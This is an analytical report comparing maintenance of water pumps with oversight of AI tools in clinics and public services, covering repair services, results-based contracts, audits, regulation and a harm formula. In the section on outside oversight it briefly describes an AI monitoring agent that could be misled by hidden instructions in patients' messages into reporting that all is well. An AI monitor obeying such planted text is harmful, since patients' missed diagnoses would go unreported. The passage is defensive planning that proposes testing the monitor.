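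A company in South Africa, Roundabout Outdoor, controlled the repairs. Users who had a fault to report were supposed to phone or text the company, which then contacted a local maintenance team. In Mozambique, about 60% of the communities visited said that the technicians came promptly. In Zambia, 75% of the pumps had no contact details on them, 63% of schools and communities did not know whom to call, and 25% of the pumps needed some repair. One school had waited five months for someone to fix a tap. (The Zambian percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so UNICEF may have visited only eight sites.)

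The situation in Mozambique later got worse. An unreleased study for the Mozambican government, reported by PBS, found PlayPumps out of order for up to 17 months and described maintenance as "a real disaster". Save the Children had helped install dozens of the pumps. Its country director told PBS that all of them had worked in December 2007 but only 13 still did.

No PlayPumps went to Zimbabwe, because the government would not waive import duties on them and wanted aid organisations to use the Bush Pump, according to Press Portal's *Fluid or Frozen Zimbabwe Bush Pump and the PlayPump*. The two pumps were therefore never compared under the same conditions, and the Bush Pump's reputation does not prove that it broke down less. Villagers could not easily repair either pump on their own. The main difference was that Zimbabwe had its own manufacturers and mechanics, while PlayPump users outside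 South Africa relied on a foreign company that did not answer to them or their governments.

### Low performance and unpaid work

Witold Rybczynski, an architect who had practised appropriate technology himself, criticised the movement in his 1980 book *Paper Heroes*. According to Village Earth's *Background Reading*, he praised several tools but accused the movement's supporters of excessive claims and unsubstantiated promises. Akubue recounts his example of biogas digesters, which make cooking gas from dung. People in India and South Korea abandoned them because they produced too little gas or the owners had too little dung. Even a digester that is cheap and easy to repair can leave a family without enough cooking fuel.

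Other critics feared that simple technology would keep poor countries poor. Once a government has trained mechanics and stocked parts for one design, it may be reluctant to switch to a better one. Some suspected rich countries of promoting simple technology to preserve their lead. Schumacher recalls in *Intermediate Technology* that opponents in Delhi called him an imperialist, a fascist and a racist. But advanced technology can also be hard to abandon. In Village Earth's summary, the economist Frances Stewart argues that local alternatives struggle to compete once a country has built its cities, infrastructure and shopping habits around imported technology.

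Akubue replies that people in India installed about two million biogas digesters between 1981 and 1995, despite some problems, and that every kind of technology has failures. He also quotes two authors who found no evidence that starting with simple technology stops countries from moving on to more complex kinds. In *Technology Choice*, Willoughby (1990) says that many critics confuse particular devices with a way of choosing among them. On this view, a digester that produces too little gas was simply not appropriate. This defends the principle but makes it hard to test, because supporters can always say after a device fails that it was the wrong choice, while a buyer needs to know that beforehand.

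The rope pump is better evidence for the defenders. It costs about $110, and local businesses in Nicaragua can make and repair every part. A study of 31 rope pumps there found that all the users did their own maintenance, even on donated pumps. The sample is small, but the result is very different from the usual record of village committees.

The objection to handing maintenance to villages is partly about fairness. *Is community management an efficient and effective model of public service delivery?* (Chowns, 2015) covers 679 water points in four districts of Malawi, where villagers were responsible for repairs. The average reported breakdown lasted 136 days. Only 11 of 86 committee members said their committee had saved enough to buy one replacement pump rod, which cost less than £10. In the 30 cases where Chowns could work out what a committee should have saved, it had 2% of that amount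 on average. Many villagers were poor or had money only at harvest time. Others had stopped paying because they believed the committee was spending the money on itself.

Malawi's policy had moved the work from paid officials to unpaid villagers, and the officials who remained could do little to help. One district water office received 59,000 kwacha for a month and spent 35,000 of it on the annual rent of its postal box. *Still barking up the wrong tree?*, a later article by Chowns, calls community management a "fig-leaf" for the failures of governments and donors, who can call the villagers lazy when a pump breaks.

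Defenders of VLOM could point to Karonga, also in Malawi, where villages had four years of support. Committees typically get about a week of training, and Colin distinguishes projects where VLOM failed from those where nobody really tried it. But he also says the cost of training and organising villages may cancel out what a government saves by ending its own repair service, at least at first. If villages need that much help, leaving maintenance to them may save the government little, while villagers still have to spend time and money on it.

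How well a pump is built may matter more than training or committees. In one part of Mangochi district, where a German project had installed most of the water points to a high standard about seven years earlier, 42% had never broken down. In part of Thyolo district, 8% had never broken down, though thieves often stole pump parts there. Across the four districts, Chowns found no statistical relationship between an active committee and a working water point.

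### Four tools for one clinic

Suppose a clinic wants help deciding which patients need a tuberculosis test. A nurse could add up points for cough, fever and weight loss on a paper scorecard. The clinic could also run a small model offline on a phone or laptop, or install a larger open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own server. Or it could send each patient's details to a hosted frontier model, one of the most capable models available, which runs on a supplier's computers.

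| Tool | What can break | Who can notice | Who can repair it | If the supplier leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper scorecard | Staff add wrongly, run out of forms or use an old version | Any nurse can check the sum, but finding a bad cut-off takes reference tests | The ministry can revise and reprint it | The clinic can carry on as before |
| Small offline model | The device fails, or the model no longer suits the patients | Staff notice a dead device, but finding wrong scores takes reference tests | A technician can fix the device, but usually only the supplier can retrain the model | The model runs until the device fails or a licence expires |
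| Open-weight model on a local server | Power, cooling or disks fail, intruders get in, or answers are poor | Staff notice an outage, but finding bad advice takes reference tests or expert reviewers | An administrator can fix the server, and a specialist team can retrain the model | The clinic keeps the files but gets no new versions |
| Hosted frontier model | The connection or service fails, a bill goes unpaid, or the supplier changes the model | Staff notice an outage, but finding bad advice takes reference tests or expert reviewers | The supplier can fix the model, and the application's builder can change its instructions | The service stops unless the application can use another model |

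A simple scorecard is easier to inspect and repair than an AI model, but its wrong results are not much easier to notice. A nurse can see exactly how a patient got seven points, but if the mix of patients has changed since researchers chose the questions, the nurse may still send sick people home without knowing it.

Rybczynski's complaint about performance also applies here, because a stable tool is not always better than one that gets worse. Suppose, using invented figures and ignoring false alarms, that the scorecard always finds 70% of cases, while the software finds 90% at first but loses three percentage points a year. The software falls below the scorecard after almost seven years, but still averages 75% over ten years. If it lost four points a year, the two would find equal numbers of cases over the decade, and any faster decline would favour the scorecard. The clinic cannot know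 how fast its software is declining unless someone tests it.

Most of these tools also require skilled people. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers and other experts from eight AI projects in health, farming, education and law. In six of the projects, a charity ran the service and a technology company did the technical work. The organisations behind the other two were large enough to have their own AI developers. The study therefore offers no example of a small clinic or school that maintains a model by itself. It also doesn't show how often projects fail, because it included only projects with active users.

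They also describe the One Laptop per Child programme, whose computers often went unused because teachers had no training and schools lacked electricity or internet connections. Citing earlier research, they warn that technology tends to amplify an institution's existing capacity and does not replace it. If that is right, a local AI server will be most useful to institutions that already have IT staff.

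### Hosted or local models

With a hosted model, a clinic needs little more than a device and an internet connection. Penda's clinics in Nairobi use AI Consult this way. The supplier's engineers can fix a software fault for every user at once, without having to travel to each site as they would to repair a PlayPump. But a clinic that gets poor answers in a local language may have no more idea whom to contact than the Zambian schools did.

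Whitehead (2026), a doctor who has worked at a public hospital in Lagos, takes the opposite position in *Offline-First AI Is the Only Kind That Makes Sense for Nigerian Healthcare*. An offline model keeps working when the internet connection drops or a foreign company closes an account. Galdon Clavell and Magaard similarly worry about depending on a single commercial model. Kenya's health ministry lost access to its medical records, which shows that the danger is real, although that system was not AI.

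Nobody seems to have compared hosted and local versions of the same tool in poorly staffed clinics over several years, but simple calculations can at least show what the choice between them depends on.

Suppose 100 clinics use a hosted model that is available 99% of the time, and each clinic's internet connection works 95% of the time. If the two fail independently, a clinic can use the model about 94% of the time. A local server that works 97% of the time would do better. But if slow repairs cut that to 90%, the clinics would lose about 3,650 clinic-days of access a year, compared with about 2,170 for the hosted model.

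The hosted model, though, would be unavailable to all 100 clinics at once for the equivalent of three or four days a year. Local servers that fail independently would leave about ten clinics without the tool on a typical day, but almost never all 100, so patients could go to a neighbouring clinic.

For silent failures, how quickly someone notices can matter more than how many clinics are affected. In the earlier example, the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. If this happens to a hosted model used by 100 clinics, together they miss about 69 extra cases before detecting the fault when they pool their results, and about 6,900 when each checks only its own. If it happens separately to local models at ten clinics, and each clinic checks only its own results, together they miss about 690 extra cases.

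So a shared fault can be much less or much more harmful than scattered ones, depending on whether anyone combines the clinics' results. Suppliers of hosted models don't automatically do this. They can see the questions and answers, but they usually have no laboratory results to compare them with.

Clinics with local models could pool their results too, if they all ran the same version. Colin draws a similar lesson from handpumps. When a country uses only a few standard models, mechanics learn to repair them more easily and shops have more reason to stock the parts. A health ministry could choose one version of an open-weight model, install it everywhere and try each update at a few clinics first. If an update worsened the results, the ministry could go back to the old version. It could do this with a hosted model only if the supplier kept the old version available.

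A team at the ministry would have to do all that work. Without one, a donor that gave every clinic its own server could repeat what Chowns criticised in Malawi, by making nurses responsible for equipment they lack the money and skills to maintain. The clinics could well be better off with a hosted model and a contract that names someone to call, even if the donor might call having their own servers local ownership.

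A clinic can also reduce its dependence on a hosted model without running a server. Keeping its own copies of the application's instructions, its patient records and a set of test cases with known answers would make it easier to change suppliers. It can keep a paper scorecard for days when the service is down, though the scorecard would need occasional checking too.

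## Oversight supplied from outside the institution

In pooled oversight, one body does the monitoring or repairs for many operators. A ministry team could, for example, test each software update before any clinic installs it. This approach has been tried more in rural water supply than in AI. Before the University of Oxford ran its free repair service in Kyuso, a district in Kenya, each handpump there broke down about twice a year. That is too little work to keep a village mechanic in practice, but a hundred such pumps could occupy a full-time team.

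Breakdowns are also unevenly spread across pumps. In the first few months after the Kyuso service became a business in 2015, two pumps accounted for nearly half of its repairs. A village with such a pump could soon run out of money, whereas a fund that many villages pay into can cover the cost.

### From village committees to repair companies

In the Central African Republic, technicians known as circuit riders travel between hand pumps to maintain them. *Determinants of rural hand-pump functionality through maintenance provision* (Fink, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2022) found that a high share of the pumps in one such programme worked, even though armed conflict sometimes kept the technicians away. Pumps near towns or near other pumps were more likely to work, so the service probably helped the most isolated villages least.

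The Kenyan business is called FundiFix, and SDSN TReNDS describes it as a kind of insurance. A village pays about $10 a month, and FundiFix covers repairs up to a yearly limit, such as $400. It promises to fix a handpump within three days and gives the village a free month if it is late. Villagers had told researchers they would pay about $10 a month, but users of only 22 of the 66 pumps in the free trial signed up at first. The main reason people gave for staying out was that they worried more about whether there would be any water than about whether the pump worked.

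The Water Services Maintenance Trust Fund's *Impact Report, 2016-2021* (2022) gives results for Kitui, the county that includes Kyuso. Professionally maintained handpumps worked 99% of the time, with an average wait of one day for a repair, compared with 86% and 43 days for pumps managed by villages. The availability formula implies that a pump with the village figures runs for about 264 days between breakdowns. If its wait fell to one day and nothing else changed, it would work 99.6% of the time, so faster repairs alone could explain the difference. However, villages chose whether to join the maintenance service, and the trust fund has an interest in the results because it pays for FundiFix's work.

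Users' fees cover only 10% to 20% of FundiFix's local costs, and those costs exclude overheads, depreciation and water testing. The trust fund makes up the difference, mostly with money from companies that pay after seeing results, including a titanium mine and a German retailer. It estimates the subsidy at roughly $1 per person a year. In 2021 it had about $134,000 of results-based funding for 72,000 users, or almost $1.90 each, so the true subsidy may be higher. Neither the national government nor the counties had put money into the fund by the time of the report.

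Other repair companies have the same difficulty. *Managing contractual uncertainty for drinking water services in rural Mali* (Wagner, Koehler and Hope, 2025) reports that professional providers generally deliver the service they promised but rarely earn enough from users to cover their costs. It studies the company UDUMA. Thirty municipalities in southern Mali gave UDUMA the exclusive right to run their handpumps for 15 years. The company promised repairs within 72 hours and regular water tests, and planned to charge users by volume.

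UDUMA expected each pump to supply at least 2,000 litres of paid-for water a day and bring in about $48 a month. The pumps supplied 544 litres a day each, and users paid for 40% of it, or about $5 a month. People had other sources of water, and the caretakers who collected the money could not make their neighbours pay. UDUMA had also taken out €2 million in commercial loans based on the contracts. In 2021 the municipalities let it switch to a flat fee of $24 a month for each handpump and test solar-powered kiosks in ten villages.

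### Paying for results

Uptime, an international consortium that works with FundiFix and UDUMA, subsidises repair companies but pays them only after they have delivered. *Delivering Global Rural Water Services through Results-Based Contracts* (McNicholl, Hope and colleagues, 2021) sets out the terms. Each quarter, a company is eligible for payment if its equipment has worked at least 96% of the time, which allows less than four days out of service. One part of the payment tops up the company's income from users to a minimum of $50 per water point or $0.50 per cubic metre. Another part matches some of what users paid, so the company always gains by collecting more.

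The first contracts, in late 2020, covered a company's entire loss plus a 15% margin. Uptime replaced them within months because companies could earn more by spending more, or by claiming they had. In the first quarter, Uptime paid $207,836 for services to about 1.3 million people, equivalent to 64 cents per person a year. Users paid about a third of the operating costs. These are the consortium's own figures.

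Paying companies only after the work is done can exclude those without savings or credit. *Quantifying Averted Disability-Adjusted Life Years as a Performance Indicator* describes a programme in Vietnam's Red River Delta in which water systems had to be paid for before the programme's payments arrived, so somebody had to borrow to meet the targets.

The 100 Million Initiative, an Oxford programme that works with Uptime, reports in its *Annual Update* (2026) that Uptime's contracts covered more than 5 million people in 16 countries by 2025. In Bangladesh, the government is sharing the cost of a six-year contract for 1,174 schools and health facilities. The Initiative's *Government of Zambia scales new funding model for safe drinking water* reports that a Zambian pilot repairs breakdowns at schools and clinics within 72 hours for $400 per institution a year. Uptime says the pilot met over 95%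 of its reliability and water safety targets.

Including water safety matters because the 2021 contracts paid for flowing water whether or not it was safe to drink. A similar AI contract could pay a supplier in full for software that was always available but often wrong.

### Repair speed and children's health

Even a fast repair service may not make people healthier. *The Impact of Rapid Handpump Repairs on Diarrhea Morbidity in Children* (Thomson, Stoler and colleagues, 2024) covers 840 households in Kwale County, Kenya, that used pumps repaired for free by an Oxford project. In 2015, interviewers asked whether any child in the household had had diarrhoea in the previous two weeks.

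| Repairs to the household's pump | Households | Reported diarrhoea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All within 24 hours | 123 | 5.7% |
| All within 48 hours, but some over 24 | 171 | 13.5% |
| Some over 48 hours | 546 | 12.6% |

After adjustment for income, housing and sanitation, the odds of diarrhoea were about 65% lower in households whose pumps mechanics had always fixed within a day. But the diarrhoea was self-reported, and only seven households in that group reported any. Some pumps had last broken down more than a year before the interview, so drinking dirty water during that breakdown could hardly have caused the illness. Thomson and colleagues suggest that families who trust their pump may stop collecting and storing worse water in case it breaks.

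The fastest repairs could also have gone to families who were healthier anyway. The same households had shown no advantage in 2013, before the service began. This counts against that explanation, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule it out. Thomson is also an unpaid trustee of the organisation that grew out of the project.

If the finding is right, a very good repair service did not reduce diarrhoea for most families. The mechanics finished 90% of repairs within their three-day target, but only 15% of households had a pump that was always fixed within a day. A funder that checked only the target would have counted the service as a success.

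### Four kinds of outside oversight for AI

Outside oversight of AI could come from a public unit, the supplier, an independent auditor or another AI system. Each needs access to data and enough authority to get problems fixed.

| Who oversees | Data needed | Authority needed | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National or regional unit | Scores, software versions and reference tests from many sites | Power to collect data and order a new threshold or a suspension | The ministry ignores it, or a fault at one site disappears in the average |
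| Supplier under contract | Its own logs plus the operator's reference tests | A duty to check, report and repair, with payment at stake | It judges its own work, or stops when the contract ends |
| Independent auditor | Documentation and records of what happened to people | A right of access and a right to publish | The client suppresses the report, or the system changes afterwards |
| AI agent | Logs, test cases and some reference tests | Permission to read records and alert a named person | It makes the same mistakes as the system, or nobody acts on its alerts |

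Outside oversight cannot replace the staff on site. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between checking individual outputs as they appear and overseeing a system's performance over time and compliance with rules and contracts. An outside unit can track performance across a hundred clinics, but a nurse still has to notice when a score makes no sense for the patient in the room.

A national unit would be the closest equivalent to FundiFix. It could pool the clinics' results and choose thresholds for all of them. Chile has part of this in GobLab, a university group that has worked with public agencies since 2021 to assess more than a dozen models for bias and transparency. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new AI safety institutes do not fill this role, because they test the most advanced models for dangers such as biological and cyber risks rather than monitor systems already in use.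 A unit that could only give advice might be unable to get anyone to act on it, like the Michigan employees who saw that the fraud system was wrong.

Suppliers know their software best and can repair it, and Google's regular checks in India show that a supplier can monitor well. Uptime's experience suggests how to write this into a contract. The operator could pay in full only if the software's sensitivity stayed above an agreed level in a random sample of patients, tested by a laboratory that does not work for the supplier. The sample would have to come from many clinics, since one clinic has too few cases. As in Mali, both sides may need to renegotiate when their assumptions prove wrong, but the supplier should not be able to lower the agreed level by itself.

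AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could do much of the routine work. An agent could rerun a fixed set of test cases every night, compare this month's scores with last month's and draft a report for the district officer. It could also read samples of another model's advice, as the language models in the Nairobi study did. Even with an agent, a tuberculosis programme would still need its laboratory.

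An agent helps more when its mistakes differ from those of the system it checks. Suppose 10% of a tool's answers are wrong and the agent catches 80% of them, leaving uncaught errors in 2% of all answers. Now suppose half of the wrong answers come from an outdated malaria guideline that the agent also relies on. If it catches none of those and still catches 80% of the rest, uncaught errors rise to 6% of all answers.

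An agent that reads patients' messages could also come across hidden instructions telling it to report that all is well. The unit in charge could test it by regularly planting known errors and counting how many it reports. Letting the agent switch the system off would save time in a real failure, but a false alarm could stop screening at every clinic. It might be safer to have the agent alert a named person, then that person's superior if nobody replies.

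### Independent audits and who pays for them

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in a decade, or between ten and fifteen by their strictest definition. They found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Britain alone had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024.

Some auditors had money but could not get access to the systems. Amnesty International, for example, tried and failed to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links people's records across databases. In Buenos Aires, it took a lawsuit to get access to a facial recognition system meant only for finding fugitives. Court-ordered experts found that it had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and a judge ruled the system unconstitutional.

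Between 2022 and 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, also carried out 13 lighter assessments with GIZ, the German development agency. The systems included landslide warnings in Rwanda and a tool for detecting cashew disease in Ghana. The assessors found something to improve in every one. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields, they recommended balancing the training data better between men and women and removing farmers' identities before any public release. Most of the systems were at an early stage, when such changes are easier to make, so the assessments provide little evidence of how the systems perform after years of use. Teams that followed the advice gained no certificate, no advantage in procurement and no better access to funding.

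About a dozen institutions provide most of the money dedicated to AI in development, an estimated $350 million to $600 million a year. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding, though individual grants may include such a condition without their knowledge. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to pay for evaluation out of each project's deployment budget and, before anyone knows the results, to secure the right to publish them.

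Both authors belong to Eticas, which sells audits and could gain from this proposal. Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. Both disclose these interests.

The paper treats the lack of audits as fundamentally a funding problem, which seems to conflict with its remark that state capacity is the hardest constraint encountered. A landslide warning, for instance, is useful only if officials can get it to the village and rescue people. The two claims are compatible if the one about funding concerns producing audits and the one about state capacity concerns acting on them.

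Their record supports the first claim. Each of their projects took place because a funder chose to pay for it, and small teams did the work on modest budgets. They also point to medical journals, which in 2005 made registration a condition of publishing a trial. Registrations tripled within two years. But many of those researchers already worked at capable institutions, so the example is better evidence that a rule can change what capable people do than that it can create capacity where there is little.

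Money was not enough to make the audits useful. Funders paid for audits of the child-welfare model and a national job-matching system, but neither report was released. Amnesty needed access more than money. Outside funding kept FundiFix's mechanics working, and they could repair a water pump themselves, but an auditor who finds that software is missing patients usually cannot change its threshold or call those patients back. A funder that wants results would therefore also have to pay somebody to act on the audit.

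### What the law asks of operators

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets duties for deployers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that use them. Deployers must use and monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use.

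These duties do not yet apply because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and decisions about public benefits, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

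In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only delayed the problem. The requirements might be too much for a town council with one IT technician. It could name an overseer and store the logs, but it would struggle to find someone competent to judge a model, or to give a junior employee real authority to stop one.

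The council could also comply and still miss a silent failure. If the supplier's instructions require little monitoring, the council has to do little. It has to suspend a system only once it has reason to suspect a risk, and it may never suspect one if nobody runs reference tests. Six months of logs would have been too little for Michigan's review of fraud findings, which covered 22 months.

Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, regulates some automated decisions through its Data Protection Act of 2019. When an organisation makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects solely by automated means, Section 35 requires it to tell the person affected in writing. The person can then ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not fully automated. A small office could send these notices more easily than it could monitor a model, and the notices would help it correct wrong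 decisions. But the section does not require anyone to test the system's accuracy, and it would not normally cover a tool like AI Consult, because a clinician makes the final decision.

A legal duty to audit may achieve little without enforcement. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of covered employers published one, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. A small institution would be more likely to comply if a national unit trained its overseers, kept its logs and ran the tests.

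### Dependence, local knowledge and control of data

Outside oversight can end as abruptly as any other aid. FundiFix's users covered 15% to 20% of its costs in 2018 and 10% to 20% in the trust fund's report four years later, so the company had not become less dependent on subsidies. The trust fund argues that villages cannot pay the full cost, and that relying on several funders who pay for proven results is safer than relying on one donor. In Bangladesh, the contract also includes government money. For AI, Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend paying for test sets and methods that work with any supplier's model, so an operator can keep using them after a partnership ends.

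Critics may also fear that local people will forget how to look after their own equipment. Uganda's rules are meant to prevent this. Each local water authority must hire a professional company, which contracts local mechanics, according to *Ten Factors for Viable Rural Water Services* (2021) by Whave, which is one of these companies and promotes the approach. In Kenya, villagers came to report more faults than the sensors did. SDSN TReNDS quotes an Oxford researcher who says that paying customers often notice something is wrong and phone before a pump breaks. A monitoring unit for AI could use clinic staff in the same way if it gave them a number to call and answered their calls.

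Control of data is a harder problem, because outside monitors may want patients' records, and a foreign supplier may hold them in another country. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that when the documentation, training process and affected people are in different jurisdictions, each organisation can say somebody else is responsible. They want evaluators based in the regions where the systems operate.

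Much of the monitoring can also be done with very little data. To track sensitivity, a national unit needs only two numbers from each clinic: how many people in its random sample had the disease, and how many of those the software flagged. The unit would have to visit some clinics to check the numbers. Patients' names could stay at the clinic, which needs them to call back the patients the software missed.

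## Working out how much oversight a deployment needs

A national unit that collects two numbers from every clinic still has to decide how many people to test, how soon it must notice a fault and how soon somebody must fix it. A simple formula can help with all three decisions, though it is not an established standard.

Suppose a fault makes a system wrong more often than before. Let *N* be the number of cases a month in which the system could make that mistake, *e* the increase in its error rate, and *h* the harm from each error. As before, *D* and *R* are the times to detect and repair the fault, but now in months. The harm from one failure is roughly

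*H* = *N* × *e* × *h* × (*D* + *R*)

Once a fault has occurred, the operator can do little about the first three terms, but good oversight shortens *D* and *R*. A ministry can therefore decide how much harm it would accept from one failure, put that limit in place of *H*, and work out how quickly it must act:

*D* + *R* ≤ *H* / (*N* × *e* × *h*)

Medical laboratories already reason this way. They check their analysers by running control samples with known values. According to the review *Analytical Sigma metrics*, they used to decide how often by rule of thumb, such as once a day or once a shift. In 2008 Curt Parvin introduced a model that ties the timing of checks to the risk for patients. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* (Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 35 tests at a hospital in Barcelona. The aim was to release fewer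 than one wrong result, on average, before a check caught the error. For the most accurate tests, the laboratory could process 250 to 333 patient samples between checks. For the least accurate, no checking rule was good enough, and the laboratory had to improve the test itself.

### One failure at 100 clinics

The 100 clinics in the earlier example screen 30,000 people a month, of whom 2%, or 600, have tuberculosis. A random tenth of patients get a laboratory test whatever the software finds, so 540 of the 600 depend on the software. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it misses 54 more of them each month. (The earlier totals of 69 and 6,900 missed cases were higher because they included patients whom the reference tests would catch.)

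Detecting the fall takes about 1.15 months if the clinics pool their results and about 115 months if each checks alone, as calculated earlier. The table combines each detection time with a fast and a slow repair, and gives the extra cases missed across all 100 clinics.

| Who checks the results | Repair time | Missed before detection | Missed during repair | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
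| All clinics together | 2 months | 62 | 108 | 170 |
| All clinics together | 12 months | 62 | 648 | 710 |
| Each clinic alone | 2 months | 6,210 | 108 | 6,318 |
| Each clinic alone | 12 months | 6,210 | 648 | 6,858 |

When each clinic checks alone, more than 90% of the harm occurs before anyone notices the fault, even if the repair takes a year, so a faster supplier would make little difference. Once the clinics pool their results, most of the harm occurs during the repair. Halving a two-month repair would then cut the total harm from 170 to 116, while doubling the number of reference tests would cut it to about 124.

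If the clinics tested 1% of patients instead of 10%, they would take 11.5 months to detect the fall and would miss about 800 extra cases if the repair took two months.

These figures are slightly optimistic, because 1.15 months of testing gives only an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the unit repeated the test until it detected the fall, that would take about 1.4 months on average.

Suppose the ministry will accept at most 100 extra missed cases from one failure. The clinics then have 1.85 months to detect and repair the fault. Pooled detection takes five weeks, which leaves about three weeks for the repair. To meet the laboratories' limit of one wrong result, the clinics would have to do both in about half a day. Laboratories can meet that limit because they can hold back patients' results until the next check succeeds, but clinics cannot ask people with a cough to wait the five weeks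 that detection takes.

The harm can also stop before the model is repaired. If staff could restore the original sensitivity within a week by lowering the threshold, the total would be about 76 missed cases, even if the supplier took a year to fix the model. Until then, the clinics would have to pay for more laboratory tests.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every missed patient as lost, although a clinic may be able to call some of them back. In the example with pooled checks and a two-month repair, the software would clear about 75,000 people without a reference test while it was faulty. About 340 of them would have tuberculosis, and the software would have missed half of those even without the fault. Retesting everyone would mean finding and testing about 220 people for each case. If the clinics had kept the X-rays, they could run the repaired software on them and recall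 only the people it flagged, at most about 8,700.

The formula also does not account for repeated failures. Two such failures a year would cause about 340 missed cases and leave the software faulty for more than half the year. At that point the ministry should probably replace the software, as a laboratory would replace a test that no checking rule can make safe.

The fault may also affect only some sites. If sensitivity fell to 80% at ten of the 100 clinics, the unit would take almost eight years to detect the fall from the pooled average. By then those ten clinics would have missed about 520 extra cases, three times as many as when the same fault affects every clinic. If the ten clinics all used the same type of X-ray machine and the unit compared results by machine, it could detect the fall in about a year and limit the extra missed cases to roughly 73. But each extra comparison creates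 another chance of a false alarm.

If sensitivity fell gradually, by one percentage point a month, the clinics would miss about 270 extra cases by the time sensitivity reached 80%, unless they noticed the decline before then.

Finally, a single value of *h* hides differences between people. A missed case is likely to be more dangerous for someone with advanced HIV, and tuberculosis software tends to do worse on patients with HIV. A ministry could set a stricter limit for these patients, but it would then need enough reference tests from them. The ministry should calculate the harm from false alarms separately. If the share of healthy people flagged rose by five percentage points, the clinics would need about 1,300 more laboratory tests a month but would miss no additional cases.

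### Minimum requirements

The formula and the evidence from water, health and government projects suggest a minimum for each part of oversight capacity. Nobody has tested these minimums together.

| Area | Minimum before launch | Best evidence | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | An agreed lowest acceptable accuracy, and enough reference tests on a random sample to detect a fall below it in time | Sample-size calculations and Google's regular checks in India | Strong that small samples miss moderate falls, weak on how much monitoring improves health |
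| Repair | Someone with a duty and a deadline to repair the system, and a fallback that staff can start within days | Handpump repair services in Rwanda and Kenya | Moderate for pumps, weak for AI |
| Correction | Stored inputs, scores and software versions, linked to contact details, and a way for people to challenge decisions | Michigan's review of fraud findings | One well-documented case |
| Money | A named payer for tests, staff and repairs for as long as the system is in use | Evaluations of water projects and the accounts of repair companies | Strong that users' fees often fall short, weak on what AI oversight costs |
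| Authority | A named person who can suspend or adjust the system without asking the people who chose it | Michigan and individual hospital cases | Suggestive, since it comes from a few cases |

Other organisations can meet some of these requirements for the operator. A clinic with two nurses, for example, could rely on a national unit for monitoring and a contractor for repairs. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and CHAI, an industry coalition, also allow outside organisations to do the monitoring in their guidance for American hospitals, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance advises hospitals to discuss who is responsible for monitoring when they buy a system.

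The operator needs some authority of its own. Michigan's long delay in stopping its automatic decisions would count as repair time in the formula, even though the difficulty was not technical.

An article in Think Global Health describes a similar problem in medicine. In 2016 its author was running the obstetrics department of a non-profit hospital in rural Cambodia when a woman began to bleed internally after giving birth. A colleague spent more than two hours trying to stop the bleeding before phoning for help. The patient survived. The author argues that a warning from an AI tool would have changed nothing, because the hospital had never clearly defined when staff had to call a senior doctor. This is one doctor's judgement about one emergency, but it shows how a correct alert could fail to help.

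According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers who are to notice a fault must get information in time, spot it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be permitted, able and willing to act, and the intervention must be practical at that moment. When the researchers tried their planning template on an AI hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. Minimum oversight therefore requires a named person, not just a committee.

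The cost depends mainly on how many patients the clinics test. At the invented price of $10 per test used earlier, testing 10% of patients at 100 clinics would cost $360,000 a year, and testing 1% would cost $36,000.

### Stakes and reversibility

A school that uses AI to draft newsletters needs less oversight than a hospital that uses it to diagnose disease. In the formula, *h* is small for a clumsy newsletter, and a teacher can correct the draft before sending it. A named contact for complaints and an occasional check of the output may be enough.

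Canada formally makes this distinction. Before a federal department uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people, it must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The tool's 65 risk questions cover matters such as health, rights, money, how long a decision lasts, and whether anyone can reverse it. The score puts the system into one of four levels. The Secretariat's accompanying *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the effects of decisions at the lowest level as often "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as often "irreversible and perpetual".

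The two highest levels require a person to make the final decision, and the highest also requires approval from the Treasury Board. But at every level, departments must monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision. The government also keeps the right to test a supplier's software for an audit or investigation. A small council or clinic could ask for the same right in its own contracts.

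Whether an error is reversible depends partly on the institution. Michigan could refund wrongly collected penalties, but some people had already lost their homes. A benefits office with a working appeals process and enough staff to hear cases quickly can therefore accept a somewhat longer *D* than one where appeals take a year. If the office collects penalties only after the appeal is over, many of its errors will do little lasting damage.

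The harm from a missed tuberculosis diagnosis becomes harder to reverse each month, because the patient gets sicker and may infect others. For this kind of system, the ministry should set a limit on total harm and pay for enough tests to stay within it. The ministry also needs a fallback that staff have practised.

### What existing frameworks ask for

The existing framework closest to these minimums is the *AI-GUARD Tool* (2026), which the Pan American Health Organization wrote with the Inter-American Development Bank. It sorts health AI projects into three tiers. Tuberculosis software would normally be in the top tier because it directly influences diagnosis.

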